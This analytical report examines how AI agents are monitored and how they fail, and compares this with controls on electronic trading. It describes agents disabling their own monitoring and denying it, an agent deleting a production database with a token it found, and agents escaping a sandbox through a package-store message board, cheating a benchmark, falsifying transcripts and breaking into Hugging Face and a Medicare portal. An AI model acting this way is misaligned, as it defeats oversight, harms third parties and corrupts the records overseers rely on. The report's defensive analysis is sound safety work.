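Agents can also interfere with the monitoring itself, as two incidents inside OpenAI showed in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack's history, and it treated this as a reason to disable automatic alerts to the security team. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitoring to make the program match an existing example, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

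NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System* reports that OpenAI did not rate either incident among its most severe. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has no satisfactory explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. The company also found several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

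These cases make a high coverage figure less reassuring. If agents sometimes switch off monitoring while doing something wrong, failures will be more common in the missing 0.1% of traffic than in the rest. A random gap of the same size would hardly affect the estimated failure rate. For ten million monitored trajectories, there could be up to about 10,000 unmonitored ones, and any number of those could have failed even if no failures were found in the monitored ones.

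An operator can reduce this risk by running the monitor where agents have no permission to change it. The operator can also compare the number of sessions that used the model with the number that the monitor read, and raise an alarm if they differ. This comparison does not require anyone to judge the agent's behaviour, so it still works when the agent denies having changed anything.

### What users approve

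Anthropic's records show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post reported that users approved roughly 93% of prompts.

The high approval rate alone cannot show that many users click through without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would approve 99.99%. Users refuse 3%, which would be far more than the share that was dangerous. Approval rates for plans are also a poor comparison, because a user may reject a safe plan simply to have the work done differently. Anthropic's experiment on testers is more direct evidence of inattention.

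Users also remove many prompts. In 25% of interactive sessions, permission checks are off from the start. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that many of these rules are broad enough to allow practically any command. It also says that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. The 97% figure therefore describes only the prompts that users had not removed. An operator who counts approvals without counting bypassed checks would overestimate how much people review.

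### Interruptions and irreversible actions

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The data fit that explanation but also fit others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who dislike automatic approval may give up before they gain much experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

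Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. Few of the common reasons clearly involve stopping a dangerous action, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more dangers.

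A drop in interventions is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

The time people have to intervene also varies greatly. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If an agent acted every five seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 540 actions, and someone checking every ten minutes would find 120 new ones each time.

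Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls from its customers' own agents. About 73% of these calls appeared to involve a person in some way, with a lower share for complex work (67%) than for the simplest tasks (87%). Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and the classifications sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. But some customers may review their agents' work later, which Anthropic cannot see.

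Anthropic could not link calls from the same task, so the share of calls that appeared irreversible, 0.8%, does not show how many tasks include an irreversible action. If such actions were spread independently, about a third of 50-action tasks would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as sending messages to customers, most tasks would contain none, and an operator could closely check those that did. The sample also included simulated actions and security tests, which Anthropic could not reliably separate from real use. Irreversible actions are also not necessarily harmful, since most emails to customers are presumably correct.

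### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

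This is consistent with the experiment on testers, and it comes from real work. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience, type of task or access to production systems. Some people might use manual approval because their work is dangerous, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. Assigning the mode at random would tend to even out such differences.

Because only flagged sessions were selected, the percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flagged each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm, all of which the systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share with harm would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions because those ran longer and contained more suspicious-looking actions, the share would be 2.4%. These percentages would match Anthropic's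 even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the real advantage of auto mode would be larger than it appears.

The percentages also do not give a rate for all sessions. For manual approval, that rate is

overall rate = share flagged × 6.3% + share not flagged × harm rate among unflagged sessions

Anthropic does not publish the number or share of sessions flagged, or the rate of harm in unflagged sessions. Assuming no harm in unflagged sessions, 63 manual sessions per million would contain serious unrequested harm if one in 1,000 were flagged, and 630 per million would if one in 100 were flagged. If each group had 200 flagged sessions, the percentages would correspond to about 13 and 5 sessions, and chance could plausibly explain the gap, but it could not if each group had 2,000.

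A better comparison looks feasible. If the true rates of serious harm were 63 and 24 per million sessions, a randomised experiment would need about 450,000 sessions in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's February study used Claude to classify 500,000 sessions, though for another purpose. The grading would have to be very accurate, because a model that wrongly flagged serious harm in 0.1% of sessions would produce 450 false cases in each mode, compared with about 28 and 11 real ones. People would then need to check roughly 950 sessions, which is manageable.

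### Records from outside the two developers

Other companies' accounts show how operators combine automatic approval with stricter rules for certain actions. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three Anthropic customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer left one agent running from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The company's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. When the agent reviews a colleague's code, the same engineer checks each of its comments himself.

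At Gusto, an engineer who normally uses auto mode checks every call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but its platform engineering manager does not let the agent message or email other people without approval. Although all three companies stopped checking each routine action, these engineers kept closer control where a mistake would be serious or would affect others.

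Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, and they contain no failure rates, so they are better evidence of how satisfied customers work than of how safe the arrangement is. Garner's manager also said that much of his confidence came from the company's own records of what its agents do, and that letting everyone build agents without such records would be very dangerous.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a broader source published in November 2026, analyses 695 documented incidents in which a deployed agent's failure affected someone who used or encountered it. It concludes that what a person can see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not only on the underlying model. The same model could therefore have a good record inside a company that logs every session and a poor one in a product whose users see only the final result. The collection cannot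 be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well, but it can include failures that a developer's own monitor missed.

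## Incident reports of fast and costly failures

An incident report can show how long people had to react and which check could have prevented the harm. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent deleted a database in one step. OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice.

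### PocketOS: one call in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential error and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway the deletion command. Crane says that the production database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

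Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that the agent used a token it had found and that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it.

The accounts differ on whether the backups survived. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He believed the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, and he had restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all of its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

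They also disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types that Railway already offered but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

The recovery could not undo the disruption. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

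### Why a rate could not have warned PocketOS

A token limited to web domains would have made the deletion fail, whatever the agent decided. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but it carried out the deletion anyway.

A reviewer checking the command before execution could have seen that it was a deletion nobody had asked for. The command identified the volume only by a code, so it did not show that the volume held production data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a human reviewer could have made the same guess. The safe rule would have been to hold any deletion whose target the reviewer could not identify.

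Earlier in the trajectory, the agent had taken a token from a file unrelated to its task. A reviewer who saw this step could have stopped the agent before it used the token.

System-level monitoring would not have caught the deletion in time. PocketOS's count of deleted production volumes went from zero to one, so even an alarm set to sound at the first deletion would have sounded after the data was gone. A count across all of Railway's customers would have been even less useful. If they normally deleted 1,000 volumes a day, the total would vary by about 32 from day to day by chance, and one more deletion would go unnoticed. Credential errors came earlier, but they are presumably common and usually harmless, so a rise in their rate would not have pointed to this deletion.

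Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. It now also delays deleting backups. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes, so this delay would have been long enough to save the data.

The delay applies to whole volumes. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery, and someone replied that this was a very different scenario. An agent with a database password could therefore still cause a loss the delay does not cover.

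### Hugging Face: an attack with weeks of warnings

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It relied on isolated sandboxes that had no direct internet access but shared an internal store of software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the later attack to an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

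The incident began during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff and tools noticed signs of this several times:

| Date | What they noticed | Response |
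|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No halt reported |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network scanning | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had made the store unavailable | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
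| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Later that day, they started a new message board in the rebuilt store. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working, publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and about 11 hours later they ran their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

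Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system detected the intrusion by connecting separate security signals. The company later counted about 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

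When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had the record of the attack and OpenAI had the record of the agents, but the two were not connected until nine days after the first break-in.

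### Signs visible only across agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

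The attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

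Much of this was visible in single trajectories, because the agents wrote openly about the board and about cheating. The tests had run without Codex's automated reviewer. OpenAI later ran it on some of the records in preliminary experiments and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Checking actions before execution might therefore have stopped much of the attack, even if the reviewer could not see the other agents.

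Other signs appeared only when someone compared agents. One agent coordinated others, and in a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. A reviewer who read only one of those nine trajectories would have seen a request from another agent but not the wider coordination. Some agents risked breaking their own runs to gather information for the group, and such a run, viewed alone, could look like an ordinary crash. Others read stolen data that had already been copied elsewhere, without accessing Hugging Face's production servers themselves.

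The agents' decisions were also strongly correlated. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. If each agent had decided independently, with a 1% chance of attacking, about five would have joined instead of at least 480. A developer who tested agents one at a time, with no message board, could not have predicted this from their individual failure rates.

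A monitor on the package store could have detected the group early. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By 19 July, the part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages, and on a first inspection fewer than 5% of the rest looked like normal use. Simply comparing the entries with their usual number and type would probably have raised an alarm, but someone would have needed to think of monitoring a package store for conversation.

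An operator who tracked only the overall rate of unauthorised communication could also have missed the problem. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that this rate stayed roughly constant while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Some of the records were unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one command to show a different command or result. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the altered results were in the transcripts it gave the researchers. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read different records from the ones the researchers received.

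### What OpenAI changed

Someone at OpenAI had seen the message board about six weeks before the attack, so a lack of alerts was not the main problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that even after the failure of 4 July, its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

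OpenAI now also monitors agents' reasoning and actions during the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its earlier monitoring focused on internal coding agents, so that system's high coverage figure did not apply to these tests. The company aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

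The larger change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued while staff were unsure. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored credentials in OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. With 30 minutes for notification and 30 for a decision, the new rule would have paused the agents by about 13:03, about 100 minutes before they read the credentials. If the monitor often raised false alarms, the rule would also have paused many harmless tests, which could tempt staff to raise the alarm threshold.

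OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents described their plans openly. But the company improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so success on the same records is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of attack. A page would also have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the test run.

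OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in production can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the test. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 attackers to seven, but one agent was enough to find and share the credentials. The number might be even lower, because a smaller group might never have built the board that drew in the others.

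### The Medicare portal: 84 days before the agency knew

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent a question about medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Sydney time.

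The agent read aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The damage was therefore much smaller than at PocketOS or Hugging Face, but the incident took far longer to discover.

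| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency on 10 September | About 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff reading it on 11 September | About 36 hours |

In total, about 84 days passed before Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the warning. OpenAI had emailed it to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

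If OpenAI had noticed the break-in the same day but taken just as long to report it, the agency would still have waited a month. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to inform those affected even when the information is partial. He also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

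The agency did not know about the flaw, so the delay presumably left it open to anyone else who found it. A quick warning would have come too late to stop the agent from reading the data, but it could have let the agency protect the portal from later intruders.

OpenAI found the case only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI says the search costs more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

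Late discovery also makes recent statistics look too good. Suppose that incidents occur evenly over a 30-day month and that the time to discover each one is exponentially distributed with an average of 54 days. At the end of the month, the operator would know about only 23% of that month's incidents. Counts of OpenAI's known break-ins at the end of June and the end of July would both have missed this one.

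Since then, OpenAI has begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet improperly. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one case, and OpenAI already knew to look for that kind of problem.

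The released documents also show that the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review of its response. The affair has strengthened the case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The documents are correspondence, not the inquiry's findings. They show who knew what and when, but not why the agent treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

### The layer of checking each case needed

System-level monitoring could have helped greatly in only one of these cases.

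| | PocketOS | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | One | About 700 in the attack | One |
| Time available to react | None after the command | Days | Perhaps minutes after the first refusal |
| Most useful check before harm | A narrow token, or a review of the deletion | Stronger isolation, and a review of risky actions | A review of the trajectory after the refusal |
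| Could totals or rates have warned in time? | No | Yes | Very unlikely |
| What limited the harm, or could have | Delayed deletion and separate backups | Authority to stop the tests at the first alert | Quick notice to the agency |

The agents in the Hugging Face attack left a pattern that grew for days, and OpenAI's staff could have interrupted it at several points. The PocketOS incident consisted of a single event. The Medicare agent's run was one of billions that OpenAI later searched, so it could not have noticeably changed any total. The agent's earlier failure to get restricted data was a useful warning only to a reviewer following that run.

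Permissions mattered in all three incidents. The PocketOS token could delete production data, the package store gave isolated agents a way out, and the Medicare agent could send requests to any public website. OpenAI believed that its test agents had no way out, so the Hugging Face case shows that an operator cannot treat a boundary as secure without testing it.

### What incident reports leave out

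None of these reports gives a failure rate, because none includes a count of successful actions. OpenAI's search comes closest. If it had covered two billion runs and found incidents affecting 100 organisations, the rate would be one organisation per 20 million runs, which an operator might present as 99.999995% success. But many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system, and the search was still under way. Hugging Face would also count as one organisation, although about 700 agents took part in attacking it.

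Public reports also overrepresent dramatic cases. Suppose agents cause 10,000 failures, of which 100 are severe, and people publicly report half of the severe failures but only one in 1,000 of the others. There would be about 60 reports, 50 of them about severe failures. A reader would conclude that five in six failures are severe, when the true share is one in 100.

Crane's post, about a whole company's data, spread widely. Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in the thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's own agent had deleted a volume holding about 400 megabytes of database backups while looking into a connection error. The thread shows no replies.

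Incident collections are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out failures that nobody has noticed. Any collection made before August would have left out the Medicare break-in. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving the country's government websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have detected such a case.

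Incident databases can also preserve early mistakes. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. But Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported, and Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had waited for an answer about recovery. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* correctly dates the incident to 24 April, but its *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an article that gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database links three reports to this one incident, so anyone who counted reports would count it three times.

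First accounts often change as evidence comes in. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with other government websites was normal, but the documents released in November describe the failed attempt to get non-public data from the health institute. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI also revised its account of what happened in July, and argues that such changes do no harm if the company dates them and explains what is new.

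The people who write incident reports usually have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his post, Railway was defending its product, and OpenAI had reason to stress that its commercial agents have stronger safeguards. Outside investigators help, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited them to the days around the attack, which excluded the warnings in May and the company's own response.

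Wijk and colleagues also had only six days on site and more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they had agents do most of the reading. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught some of the agents' errors, expect that others remain, and could not rule out that the agents had misled them. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. The broad outline is well supported, because the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own records agree on it. The finer counts, such as the share of messages about each project, are less certain.

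A single well-documented case can still disprove a claim that a failure cannot happen, and it gives operators a realistic test. An operator could use dummy data to recreate the PocketOS sequence, in which the agent meets a credential error, finds a token in an unrelated file and requests the deletion of a volume identified only by a code. This would show whether the operator's checks stop the deletion, even though nobody knows how often agents attempt one.

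## The record of electronic trading and the rules it produced

Reports on failures of AI agents go back only a few years, but stock markets have used software that acts faster than its supervisors for much longer. Regulators have responded to that software's failures with binding rules. In 2010, programs that were each following their owners' instructions together caused a sudden crash in US markets. In 2012, a faulty program at one broker made millions of unwanted trades.

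### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how the router failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

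The fault involved an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required it.

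Knight had installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July. But the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the staged rollout did not reveal how the eighth server would handle the new orders. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

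When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Staff tried to find the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and eventually lost more than $460 million.

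On average, Knight made about 1,500 trades and lost about $170,000 every second. The average trade was for only about 100 shares and lost about $115, so a limit on order size would probably have stopped few of these trades. The problem was obvious from the totals, because the router made almost 19,000 trades for each parent order. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control for this, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

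When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop the router. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million within the first second. Knight's monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. An automatic stop at the existing limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

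The SEC's rule on such controls had been in force for a year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the company met it, after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. The department had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another part of Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight changed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

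### The flash crash: programs that followed their instructions

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If other traders doubled their trading, for whatever reason, the program's target selling rate also doubled.

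It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while the price fell 5.1%. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover. But some shares and funds that traded elsewhere kept falling. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below where they had started.

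In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified the account behind each trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly, did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level.

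The market could crash even if every one of these programs followed its instructions. A price limit in the mutual fund's program could have slowed its selling, but no firm could see the whole pattern from its own orders. The same could happen with AI agents that belong to different companies and respond to each other.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Its main requirement is that brokers check every order before it is executed. The check must be automated if any electronic system helps to execute the order.

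The check covers each order alone and combined with earlier ones. Suppose a broker limits a customer to $500,000 per order and $5 million in total. The software would block a $600,000 order for its size, and it would block the eleventh order for $480,000 because the total would reach $5.28 million. The broker must also screen for duplicate orders and for unusual prices or sizes, including over a short period. These requirements are meant to stop errors like Knight's, in which a router repeatedly sent orders for customers whose requests it had already filled.

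The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limit during the day. The same separation would have helped in the cases where OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring.

The rule sets no maximum order size. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the limits to the broker's reasonable business judgement, but calls for the broker to explain how it chose them and to keep checking that they are appropriate. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

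This flexibility lets firms set limits that suit their business, but also limits that are too loose. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists unreasonable limits among the failings it has found. Other firms exempted some types of order or ran several separate control systems without considering their combined exposure. FINRA also found inadequate procedures for raising limits temporarily and for returning them to their earlier values.

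Some controls reject an order outright (hard blocks), while others hold it until a person decides whether to release it (soft blocks). For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons for releasing an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This would help a firm notice when staff approve everything, although the supervisor could also become inattentive.

FINRA also suggests comparing the price of later child orders with the price when the first one went out. Suppose a program may pay up to 2% more than the latest price, and each order costs 1% more than the one before. Every order passes the 2% limit, even though the tenth costs 9% more than the first. A 5% limit measured from the first order would stop the program at the sixth order.

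### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges also have their own controls, which can limit the damage from errors that a broker's checks miss. Under the US limit up-limit down rules, trades in a share must stay within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the band is usually 5% on either side. If the market for a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

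Falls in the S&P 500 index, rather than in a single share, trigger market-wide trading halts. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither of these halts applies late in the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The halts in force in 2010 had different thresholds, and the flash crash did not trigger them.

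These controls limit how far prices can move before traders have time to react, but a firm can still lose a lot of money within those limits. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but many of its other trades were at more ordinary prices. Price bands would not have stopped much of the error, but a limit on Knight's total position would have applied to all of it.

### The European rules for algorithmic trading

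The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) gives more detailed requirements. Before deploying a trading algorithm, a firm must test it in a separate environment, have a designated person authorise it, and limit its orders, positions and number of markets. A designated person must also review material changes to the live system, and the firm must record who made and approved them. Even with these measures, Knight would have needed to check what was installed on each server.

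Before each order enters the market, automated controls check its price, value and volume. Firms must also limit how many messages their systems send and how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Such a stop could have halted Power Peg while Knight's staff were still looking for the cause.

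Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must monitor trading in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Companion rules on EUR-Lex set the same maximum for trading venues. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000 and each further minute about $10 million. The regulation requires staff to take remedial action as soon as possible but sets no specific deadline.

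The fleet that takes a million actions a day would take about 58 in five seconds, and on average fewer than one of those would be irreversible.

The kill function must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. To use it selectively, the firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a kill function could have stopped Knight's position from growing but could not have removed it. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market.

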